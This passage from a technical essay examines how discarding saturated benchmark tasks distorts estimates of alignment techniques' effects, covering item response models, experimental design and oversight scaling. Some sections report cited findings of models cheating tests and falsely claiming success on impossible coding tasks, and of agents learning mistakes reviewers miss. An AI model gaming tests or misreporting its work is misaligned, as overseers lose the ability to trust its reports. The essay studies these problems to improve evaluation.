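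*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It applied the formula of the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In this version, C is a model's capability, which replaces ability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination.

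The expected scores stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every α. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by setting D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models provide too few links.

On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The difference is about a year of progress among the best models, which the researchers estimate at 0.55 units. For WinoGrande, the formula gives scores of 89% for GPT-4.5 and 93% for GPT-5. A cut-off at 90% would keep the benchmark for GPT-4.5 and drop it for GPT-5, but the other benchmarks would still place both models on the same scale.

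The estimated rate of progress was fairly stable when Ho and colleagues left out random sets of benchmarks. Over 100 trials, the median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. But a saturation filter doesn't remove benchmarks at random. Their closest test of such a filter was in simulations of AI progress with and without a sudden speed-up, where they kept only scores within limits such as 5% and 95%. The method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of the simulations without one.

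Scores near the floor can bias estimates even in a linked analysis. The newest and hardest benchmarks had few high scores, so most of their data came from the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. Using such estimates to fill in missing gains would carry the error into the trend line.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues tried a version in which scores rise in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. The two versions differ most near the ends. On the straight line, a technique that adds a fixed amount of capability raises the score by the same number of points at 50% as at 85%, and by nothing once the score is at 100%. The gain calculated for a saturated task that the team never measured can therefore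 depend heavily on the assumed shape, which the team can do little to test with the existing scores.

Linking on a single scale also assumes that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. Wu and Lo's results cast doubt on this for small models, and Ho and colleagues found exceptions among large ones. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains an index based on Ho and colleagues' method. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. A high position on a linked scale is therefore weak evidence about kinds of work that the linked benchmarks don't cover.

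The most serious problem for trends in a technique's effect arises when the effect varies from task to task. In the example where the technique adds 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 on the easy, middle and hard tasks, linking correctly places the untreated models at 0, 2 and 4. But the estimated gains in ability would still be roughly 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, because each model's estimate comes from the tasks that passed its filter. The team can discover the mistake by comparing the technique's effect on each task across models. The effect is 0.6 on the middle task for all three models, 1.0 on the easy task for both models that kept it, and 0.2 on the hard task for both that kept it.

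## Inferring effects on tasks beyond human ability

Comparing a technique's effects task by task works only when someone can score the results. Researchers also want to know whether a technique will work on *beyond-human tasks*, which people can neither do nor reliably check by themselves. One example might be judging whether a very long safety argument written by an AI system is sound. To estimate a technique's effect on such tasks, researchers have to start from tasks they can score and make an inference with four premises:

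1. The technique helps on tasks that people can score.
2. Its effect changes with task difficulty in a known way.
3. The same pattern continues beyond the hardest scored task.
4. Beyond-human tasks lie on the same scale of difficulty as the scored ones.

Experiments can directly test whether a technique helps on scored tasks, and some techniques do help. For example, the methods in Chen and colleagues' study also worked on new benchmarks and larger models. The other three premises have much less support, and discarding saturated tasks makes it especially hard to learn how the effect changes with difficulty.

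### Two effects that look alike in the middle

Suppose one technique adds 1 to a model's log-odds of success on every task. Another adds 1 − 0.2 × b, where b is the task's difficulty, so its effect falls as tasks get harder, as in the earlier five-task example. The table shows the scores of a model with an ability of 0.

| Difficulty | Baseline score | With the constant effect | With the falling effect |
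|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| −1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 6.9% |

On tasks with difficulties between −1 and 1, the two techniques' scores never differ by more than 5 points. A score near 50% on 200 prompts has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a team that tested only these tasks could easily fail to tell the two apart.

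The difference matters on harder tasks. Suppose a future model has an ability of 6, and each technique's effect depends only on the task's difficulty. On a task with a difficulty of 6, the untreated model succeeds half the time. The constant effect raises its success rate to 73%, but the falling effect, now −0.2, lowers it to 45%.

### Why nearly saturated tasks help to measure the trend

The untreated model's log-odds fall by 1 for each unit of difficulty. The technique with the constant effect leaves this slope unchanged, while the technique with the falling effect steepens it to 1.2 per unit. The team has to measure the slope to tell the two techniques apart.

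The easiest place to see a change in slope is far from the curve's *midpoint*, the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. If the slope changes by a small amount s, the log-odds at a distance d from the midpoint change by d × s. But each answer far from the midpoint provides less information about the log-odds. If the team knows the midpoint and the slope is close to 1, these two factors combine to give:

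information about the slope = d² × P × (1 − P)

| Chance of success | Distance from the midpoint | Information about ability | Information about the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 92% | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 98% | 4 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

An item at 98% provides less than a tenth as much information about ability as an item at 73%, but over 40% more about the slope. The same pattern holds for low scores, so an item at 8% is as informative as one at 92%.

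Statisticians have studied where to measure such curves when planning experiments like insecticide tests, which record how many insects die at each dose. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, show that when both the midpoint and the slope are unknown, the best plan by a common criterion is to take half the measurements where the chance of success is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. If only the slope matters, the best points are further out, at 8.3% and 91.7%. The formula above still applies in that case, even if the midpoint is unknown, because taking equal numbers of measurements on both sides keeps errors in the midpoint from affecting the slope estimate.

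Researchers who measure human perception have found a similar pattern. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* compared several methods of choosing how strong a stimulus to present next. The methods located the threshold about equally well, but the one that also tested stimuli with very high and very low success rates estimated the slope best. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because it assumed the same type of curve that the simulations used to generate the answers.

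Atkinson and Woods also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an informative experiment should keep the chance of success between 15% and 85%, which seems to favor filtering. A team that follows this rule loses little information about the slope if it has plenty of tasks close to those limits, because measurements at exactly 15% and 85% provide only 13% less information than measurements at the best points. The team loses more if the filter leaves only tasks near the middle.

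Suppose a team has seven tasks with difficulties from −3 to 3, and the technique's true effect is 1 on every task. The team scores the model on 200 prompts per task with the technique and 200 without it, and fits a straight line to the effects in log-odds. The last column shows the range of effects the team would predict for a task of difficulty 6 if the team's data matched the true effect exactly.

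| Baseline scores kept | Tasks left | Standard error of the slope | The same with 1,400 prompts in each condition | 95% interval for the effect at difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 5% to 90% | 5 | 0.096 | 0.081 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 15% to 85% | 3 | 0.170 | 0.111 | −1.0 to 3.0 |

The constant and falling effects differ in slope by 0.2, which is 2.7 standard errors with all seven tasks but only 1.2 with the middle three. Only the full set rules out harm at a difficulty of 6. Using the saved prompts on the remaining tasks recovers some of the lost precision, especially under the milder filter.

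Tasks can also be too easy to be informative. In one of Atkinson and Woods's examples, an experimenter chooses measurement points that would be best for a curve a quarter as steep as the real one. Nearly every trial is then certain to succeed or certain to fail, and the experiment needs about 17 times as many trials as the best plan. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, a review of this field, explains that the best points depend on the curve the experimenter is trying to measure. One solution is to start with a rough guess and use the first results to choose later measurements. An alignment team could do the same by running a few prompts on every task before deciding which tasks to use for the rest.

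### Faulty answer keys and hidden bends

Faulty answer keys distort the measured slope more than the measured average gain. Suppose the key is wrong for 2 of every 100 prompts, and correct answers to those prompts are marked wrong. On the task with a difficulty of −3, the falling effect is 1.6 in log-odds, but the team would calculate 0.84. On the task with a difficulty of 0, the same error rate would only lower the result from 1.0 to 0.97. If all seven tasks had this error rate, a straight line fitted to their effects would fall only about half as steeply as it should. The team would then predict a small benefit at a difficulty of 6 instead of slight harm.

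Perception researchers have a similar problem when people press the wrong button on an easy trial. *Perception of saccadic reaction time* handles this by adding a *lapse rate* to the logistic curve, so that the curve levels off below 100%. An alignment team could do the same for answer-key errors. To estimate the lapse rate, it would need some tasks so easy that the model itself almost never gets them wrong, which is another reason to keep saturated tasks. But error rates may differ between tasks, so assuming a single rate could also bias the slope.

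Even perfect data on easy tasks can't reveal a change that happens only on hard ones. Suppose a technique's effect is 1 up to a difficulty of 3 and then falls by 0.5 per unit. The effect would be 1 on all seven tasks in the example but −0.5 at a difficulty of 6. The interval of 0.2 to 1.8 doesn't allow for this, because it is calculated on the assumption that the effect changes linearly with difficulty.

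For the same reason, a team shouldn't use only two tasks, even though putting all its prompts on the right two would give the most precise slope. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the team couldn't check for a bend. Tasks of intermediate difficulty make that check possible, and the hardest tasks that people can score are the most useful for finding a bend at the hard end.

### Evidence on generalization across difficulty

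Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that training on questions of one difficulty often does little to improve performance on much harder or easier ones. They used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of each question in six mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks, based on the answers of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

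The gains were largest on questions about as hard as the training questions and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, for example, models trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but their performance dropped quickly on the harder half. When the gap was large, a model sometimes did worse than before training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse on the easy ones.

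The pattern varied by benchmark and model. Training on any group made almost no difference on ARC, a set of school science questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, gains carried over moderately well across difficulties for Qwen models but mostly not for Llama models. The smallest benchmark had only about 76 questions per group, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

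Earlier studies disagreed about how far gains carry over from easy questions to hard ones. A 2024 study found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suggest that such studies may have overestimated the effect because they often relied on human judgments of difficulty and divided questions into only two or three groups. With such broad groups, some "hard" test questions may be only slightly harder than the training questions.

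These experiments used ordinary training on correct answers, so they don't measure how the effect of an alignment technique changes with difficulty. But they are a reason to doubt that a gain near the hardest scored tasks will continue on much harder ones. Kordi and colleagues also warn that a good score on a benchmark of only very hard problems doesn't guarantee a good score on easy ones, so a team that keeps only hard tasks can't assume the technique works on the easy tasks it dropped.

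Some alignment failures become more common when a task is too hard. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) collects examples from system cards. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A model that can complete a task honestly has little reason to do either, so evaluations on easier tasks could miss these failures completely.

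### Plateaus in oversight

A trend can also level off. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which one AI model tries to catch or stop another. It proposes that a model's skill at a particular game follows a three-part curve as its general ability increases. Below some level of ability, the model is too weak to play, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, after which further ability adds nothing.

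They tested this curve with a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models read the rules and wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers had the programs play each other. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The results showed all three parts of the curve, although some weaker models deviated from it. The upper plateau began once models found the best strategy.

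Data from below the plateau can't show where it starts. Suppose the guard's skill rises point for point with its general rating up to 1,300 and then stops, while its opponent's skill keeps rising. When both have a general rating of 1,300, they are equally skilled and the guard wins half the time. When both reach 1,700, the opponent is 400 points ahead in skill, so by the Elo formula the guard wins only 9% of the time. A straight line fitted to the results below 1,300 would have predicted that the guard would still win half the time.

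Engels and colleagues also forecast how well weaker systems could oversee much stronger ones in four more realistic games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. Those forecasts assume that the straight-line trends in skill continue without leveling off. Skill can plateau, as it did in the counting game, but that game has a known best strategy. Real oversight may have no such limit, or may reach one at a level nobody has observed yet.

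### Whether beyond-human tasks fit the scale

The example with a difficulty of 6 assumes that beyond-human tasks are harder for AI models than any scored task, but a task that people can't do may be easy for a model. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty estimates with human-based measures, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and most of the correlations were close to zero. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in one set of mathematics problems. In that same set, the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. The questions that models found hardest may therefore include some that people find very easy.

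The model-based scale did generalize to new models. When Kordi and colleagues tested it on the Qwen3 family, which they had not used to estimate the difficulties, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of tasks to the hardest. But this result doesn't show where a task belongs on the scale if nobody can score any model's answers to it.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that language models were far better than people at predicting whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. The researchers could score the predictions because they knew each writer's gender. Giving the models examples labeled by people failed to bring out their full ability.

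If tasks beyond human ability are at the easy end of the difficulty scale, like this one, the saturated tasks that researchers discard may be the best guide to a technique's effect on them. For example, the effect that falls as difficulty rises is 1.6 at a difficulty of −3. In that case, a team that kept only tasks of middling difficulty might worry about harm on harder tasks when the tasks it cares about are easy ones.

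Difficulty may not be the only important difference between tasks, either. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) examined two approaches to getting truthful answers to questions that people can't judge. One is to train a model on easy questions with reliable answers, in the hope that it will also answer harder ones truthfully. The other is to use no correct answers and instead look for patterns, such as answers that are consistent with each other. Both had worked well on standard datasets, but Canavan and colleagues suspected that those datasets were unusually convenient.

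To find out, they built datasets with three kinds of complication:

- **Distracting features:** In one dataset, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were true, but most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead.
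- **Unbalanced examples:** In one training set, 99% or even 100% of the computer commands were safe, although the test was to tell safe commands from malicious ones.
- **Questions without a factual answer:** One dataset mixed mathematics with statements of political values. A good method should have been confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the values.

No method was reliable on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The mathematics problems with distracting features were otherwise the same as before, so the worse results can't be due to harder mathematics. The experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might do better. The researchers could see the failures only because they had the correct answers. On a real task beyond human ability, a team might not notice that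 a method had learned to detect political leaning instead of truth.

### Predicting what nobody can score

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that more experiments on scored tasks can't settle how a technique will generalize to tasks that nobody can score. They are concerned about a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making later AI systems safe. They distinguish *crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear standard of success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but are systematically wrong on others. Bowkis and colleagues think these others include deciding whether a body of research shows that an AI system is safe.

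Training agents on human approval doesn't solve the problem, because they may learn to make mistakes that reviewers overlook. The alternative is to train them on a related task that is easier to score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that they will also become good at designing new ones. But researchers would have to score the new designs to measure whether the skill carries over. They therefore need either a theory that reliably predicts generalization or a better way to score the difficult task.

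Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating studies as independent evidence when they share the same assumptions. Studies that filter tasks in the same way could have this problem. Suppose ten experiments each estimate a technique's effect on hard tasks with an independent random error of 0.4 in log-odds, and all share a second error of about the same size because they left out the same kinds of tasks. Someone who knew only about the random errors would expect the average of the ten estimates to be off by about 0.13, but it would be off by about 0.42 because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

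The best reply is that researchers may never need to predict very far ahead. In *Alignment is not solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike expects AI systems that do alignment research to emerge through many small improvements, so safeguards can improve along with them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith adds that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of evaluating.

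Predictions that extrapolate less are also more precise. In the seven-task example, the 95% interval for the effect is 0.4 to 1.6 at a difficulty of 4, compared with 0.2 to 1.8 at a difficulty of 6. If the team can then score tasks at 4, it can correct its fitted line before predicting the effect at 5.

This reply is convincing as long as someone can score the results after each step. If nobody can, going from 3 to 6 in three steps is no safer than doing it in one jump. Bowkis and colleagues add that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. Leike acknowledges that fuzzy tasks may become a bottleneck because nobody knows how to evaluate them reliably, and Carlsmith thinks some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. The disagreement is largely about how long people, with help from AI, can keep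 checking the work.

Results on easy tasks are still useful as a warning. In an earlier essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that if researchers can't align today's systems, they shouldn't expect to align systems that are harder to align, but that success today doesn't guarantee success later. Saturated tasks are well suited to this purpose because their scores have the most room to fall if a technique does harm.

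### Stand-ins with known answers

Researchers can practice on tasks that are too hard for one group of people but that someone else can score. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave people difficult questions and an unreliable AI assistant to talk to. People using the assistant did much better than the assistant alone or people without it.

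Bowkis and colleagues suggest two further stand-ins for tasks beyond human ability. In one, non-experts supervise an AI system on a task, and experts then score the result. In the other, an AI system tackles a research problem that scientists solved after the system's training cutoff. The impossible coding tasks can also act as stand-ins when testing honesty, because any claim to have completed one honestly must be false.

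With stand-ins, a team can test its predictions. It could measure a technique's effect on tasks that non-experts can score, predict its effect on the expert tasks, and then ask the experts to check. A series of successful predictions would be evidence that the method works for predicting effects on expert tasks from effects on non-expert tasks. It would be weaker evidence that the method works for tasks beyond the experts' ability, where AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for.

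Researchers can now get past this limit in mathematics. AI systems have proved theorems that people had been unable to prove, and a *proof checker*, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can confirm the results. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes mathematics as an exceptional case because the checker tests exactly what the user wants, a valid proof of a precisely stated theorem. A team could therefore measure whether a technique such as debate helps models prove theorems that no person has proved. It could also measure one kind of honesty by counting how often a model claims to have a proof that the checker rejects.

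A valid proof is evidence of mathematical ability, but a model that can prove difficult theorems may still deceive its users about other things. Honesty about proofs also doesn't guarantee honesty where no checker exists. A model may learn not to overclaim in mathematics because training catches every false claim there, but still leave an inconvenient result out of a research summary. No program can check whether a summary is fair the way a proof checker can check a proof.

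For other fields, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose writing down many requirements for good behavior, training a system on some of them, and testing it on others. Each requirement has its own examples, scoring rule and threshold for acceptable performance. If the test requirements are drawn at random from a collection, the results show how well the system meets the collection as a whole.

Their simplest method gives a guarantee but needs a lot of data. It compares the system's average squared shortfall, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the training requirements and on the whole collection. To estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, it is enough to draw about 3,500 requirements at random with ten examples each, or 35,000 examples, and another 35,000 from the training requirements, for a total of about 70,000.

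The guarantee covers only the collection that the requirements came from. If a team removes requirements that the untreated system already meets, the result no longer applies to the full collection. Requirements that nobody can write a scoring rule for can't be in the collection, so even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the system meets them.

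## Ways to keep saturated tasks in the analysis

A team that keeps its saturated tasks still has to measure small gains despite noise and faulty answer keys. Researchers can make this easier by getting more information from each task or by choosing a suitable statistical model. If they leave tasks out, they can calculate how much the missing results could change their conclusions.

### Repeated tries and close variants

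If a model passes a prompt with probability p on each independent try, it passes k times in a row with probability p^k. At 98% per try, the chance of 16 passes in a row is 72%. At 99% it is 85%, so a difference of one percentage point grows to 13. The next table shows how this changes the measured gain from a technique that adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every try.

| Baseline score on one try | Gain on one try | Gain when 4 of 4 must pass | Gain when 16 of 16 must pass |
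|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.3 points | 4.8 points | 16.3 points |
| 85% | 8.9 points | 25.6 points | 29.1 points |
| 50% | 23.1 points | 22.3 points | 0.7 points |

Requiring 16 passes makes the gain on the saturated task easy to see, but it pushes the score on the 50% task close to zero. A team that uses the 16-pass score should also report the one-try score, or choose k for each task before testing the technique. If all tries have the same independent chance of success, the stricter score increases the gain and its standard error by roughly the same factor, so the gain looks larger but is no easier to detect.

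Real failures are less evenly spread, and repeated tries can show where they fall. In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues gave models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question in a family four times. One mistake in a family's 24 answers lowers its score to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to that question leave out the mistake.

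The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try but averaged 86% on the strictest score. The last column below shows what the strictest score would be if each model's failures were randomly distributed.

| Model | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right if failures fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

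All three models beat the figures in the last column because many of their failures fall on the same questions every time, especially Astra's. More of Sol's failures are occasional. Based on the published confidence intervals, Astra's lead over Sol is about 0.5 standard errors on one try and 1.6 on the strictest score. Neither lead is statistically significant, but the strictest score separates the two models better.

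The exam also shows how a saturated score can hide the effect of an intervention. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right stayed near 100%, but its chance of getting all 16 right rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. The rise was 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 points on questions about images.

Such a strict score is sensitive to rare problems that have nothing to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score by 4.4 points. An audit of the automatic grader found that about 0.3% of all answers were marked wrong but may have been correct. If such errors occurred at random, they alone would spoil nearly 5% of otherwise perfect sets of 16 answers.

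Kelly and colleagues also filtered out saturated tasks. They kept an original question only if any of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar rule to the variants. The exam's failure rates are therefore probably higher than those on ordinary easy questions.

### Answer probabilities and partial credit

On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to each option before it picks one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 98% on every question, and a technique raises this to 99.3%. If the model always picks the most likely option, it scores 100% before and after, but researchers can still see the change in the probabilities, without running the questions repeatedly.

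*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combines such probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong answers in a single two-parameter model. In its simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the estimates of item difficulty and discrimination more than adding the same number of models with only right-or-wrong answers. Adding the noisier right-or-wrong answers to already precise data could make the estimates worse, because the method weighted all observations equally.

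The simulations assumed that both kinds of data have the same expected value. This may not hold in practice, because the probability of an answer under one prompt can differ from how often a model reaches that answer after reasoning. Many recent models reason before they answer, so the probability of the correct option isn't directly available, and some companies don't reveal probabilities. A technique might also make a model more confident in every answer without making it behave better.

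Partial credit is another way to get more than a pass or a fail from each answer. In Humanity's First Exam, 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined were off by one or had a single wrong element. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* that most item response methods for AI accept only right-or-wrong scores, and they extend the approach to continuous scores. But on a task with a baseline of 98%, partial credit for failed answers adds detail about only 2% of the answers. To learn more from the other 98%, the scoring must also distinguish between passing answers, for example by whether an agent checked with the user before deleting a file.

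### Transcripts of successful attempts

A transcript records how a model solved a task, including its reasoning and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether transcripts of correct answers can predict how well a model will do on harder questions. It covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and grouped models by the half-year of their release.

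For each group of new models, the researchers used the previous half-year's models as references. They counted a question as saturated if the three most capable references had all answered it correctly. The prediction methods used only correct transcripts from up to 100 saturated questions in each field. To measure each new model's true ability, the researchers applied item response theory to the remaining, harder questions.

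The best method was *pairwise judging*. An AI judge compared two correct transcripts for the same question and predicted which came from the more capable model. The researchers repeated each comparison with the transcripts in the opposite order, because judges can favor one position. They used comparisons between reference models of known ability to convert the judge's choices into an ability estimate for each new model.

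Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26. The baseline, which assigned every new model the average ability of the references, had an error of 1.37, 5.3 times as much. Asking a judge to score one transcript at a time had an error of 1.01, which was not significantly better than the baseline.

The baseline was easy to beat because it didn't account for the tendency of new models to be more capable than older ones. The study's ability estimates for coding suggest that even a baseline given the average ability of each new group would have had an error of roughly 0.4, compared with 0.14 for pairwise judging. The advantage of pairwise judging was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

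The method failed badly on the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics, it underestimated the abilities of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period, and hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced it only to 3.37. A judge that has learned to recognize capable work from older models can misjudge a new kind of model.

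The definition of saturation also mattered. Under the main definition, pairwise judging had 19% of the baseline's error. When the researchers counted a question as saturated only if every reference and new model solved it, that figure rose to 49% overall and 118% in science. The correct answers of weaker models may be the easiest to recognize as such, and the stricter rule removed the questions those models failed.

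An average squared error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability, half the effect of a technique that adds 1 to the log-odds. The method is therefore too imprecise for many alignment experiments. The technique could also mislead the judge by changing the model's writing style. A judge could more directly compare safe transcripts from a model with and without the technique and say which came closer to causing harm, but the study didn't test this.

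### Tobit models and hip surgery

In Wang and Li's simulations, a Tobit model removed nearly all the bias that score caps caused in a before-and-after comparison. But the model can fail when the groups being compared have different baselines, as *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* (Sayers, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2020) shows.

The researchers asked whether heavier patients benefit less from hip replacement. Patients rate their hips from 0 to 48 before and after surgery, and many score the maximum afterward. The researchers simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 patients for each of several situations. The table shows the average estimated difference in gain, in points, for each step up in weight category.

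| Simulated situation | True difference | Ordinary comparison of gains | Simple Tobit model of gains | Multilevel Tobit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier patients start lower and gain equally | 0 | +1.10 | −0.72 | −0.01 |
| All groups start level, and heavier patients gain less | −3 | −1.36 | −3.04 | −3.03 |
| Heavier patients start lower and gain less | −3 | −0.26 | −3.78 | −3.04 |

The simple Tobit model works only when the groups start at the same level, as they do on average in a randomized trial. An alignment team meets this condition if it randomly chooses which copies of a model receive a technique, but not if it compares the technique's effect on small and large models, because small models usually start lower. The ordinary comparison would then make the technique look better for small models even if it helped models of both sizes equally, and a simple Tobit model could make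 it look better for large ones.

The multilevel model treats each patient's starting point and true gain as separate unknowns. It needed a third measurement to tell real differences between patients from measurement error. With only two, the researchers had to guess the size of the error. The estimates were still close to the truth in most cases, but the confidence intervals were too narrow. An AI team can estimate this error more easily by running the same model twice.

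The results also depended on the method in data from 162,513 real patients. Heavier patients appeared to gain more in the ordinary comparison and less in the simple Tobit model, while the multilevel model showed no relationship. Sayers and colleagues nevertheless recommend avoiding a measure with a ceiling where possible, since "design trumps analysis in most scenarios".

Tobit models suit graded scores, such as a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, when many answers get the top grade. They suit pass rates less well, because a score of 98 out of 100 isn't at the cap and a logistic model already accounts for the 100% limit.

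### Response models with task-specific effects

A team can also fit a multilevel response model that lets a technique's effect differ between tasks, like the one Gilbert and colleagues used for randomized trials. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) notes that the model extends easily to answers scored on more than two levels, so a team could combine it with partial credit.

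The model also estimates the effect on each task, by taking a weighted average of the task's own result and the overall average. If σ is the standard deviation of the task-specific effects, the weight on the task's own result is:

weight = σ² / (σ² + squared standard error of the task's own result)

A hierarchical model reduces noise by pooling results across tasks, but it can hide harm on a saturated task. Suppose a technique's effects average +1 in log-odds, with a standard deviation across tasks (σ) of 0.4, and the team runs 200 prompts per task in each condition. On one task the technique does harm, with an effect of −1. If that task's baseline is 50%, the score falls to 27%, and the model estimates an effect of −0.6. If the baseline is 98%, the score falls to 94.7%, and the model estimates +0.4, because the task's own result is so imprecise on the log-odds scale that the estimate comes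 mostly from the other tasks. A team should therefore also check the raw scores on saturated tasks.

Response models can also correct for missing results, as in linking through shared tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), a simulation study, compared these models with plain averages when systems had attempted different mixtures of easy and hard items. The averages gave misleading rankings, while a two-parameter response model recovered the true ones. But a two-parameter model also generated the simulated answers, so the result shows what the method can do when its assumptions hold.

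*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined conditions closer to those of real AI benchmarks, which have far more items and far fewer test takers than most human exams. It compared four ways of fitting item response models under 18,000 conditions, using simulations based on six widely used benchmarks. Classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. An alignment experiment is likely to meet both of these conditions, since it may include only three small models and one large one.

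Running the same models more often doesn't solve this because, as Takayama and Shimizu explain, repeated answers reduce noise but don't add independent test takers. Even a long list of models may contain few distinct ones. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they included only 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper describes this as harmless for estimating difficulty, and difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992. But both halves probably included models from the same families, so this agreement is weak evidence of how well the estimates would fit a new family.

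A team with only a few models can borrow difficulty estimates from a larger study instead of fitting its own. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data for safety benchmarks. The borrowed estimates could still be wrong for the team's models, particularly on saturated items, whose exact difficulty is hard to estimate.

### Testing a random sample of saturated tasks

A team that can't run every saturated task can test a random sample of them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains how to correct an average when some items had a lower chance of selection than others. The method, *inverse propensity weighting*, divides each result by the item's chance of selection.

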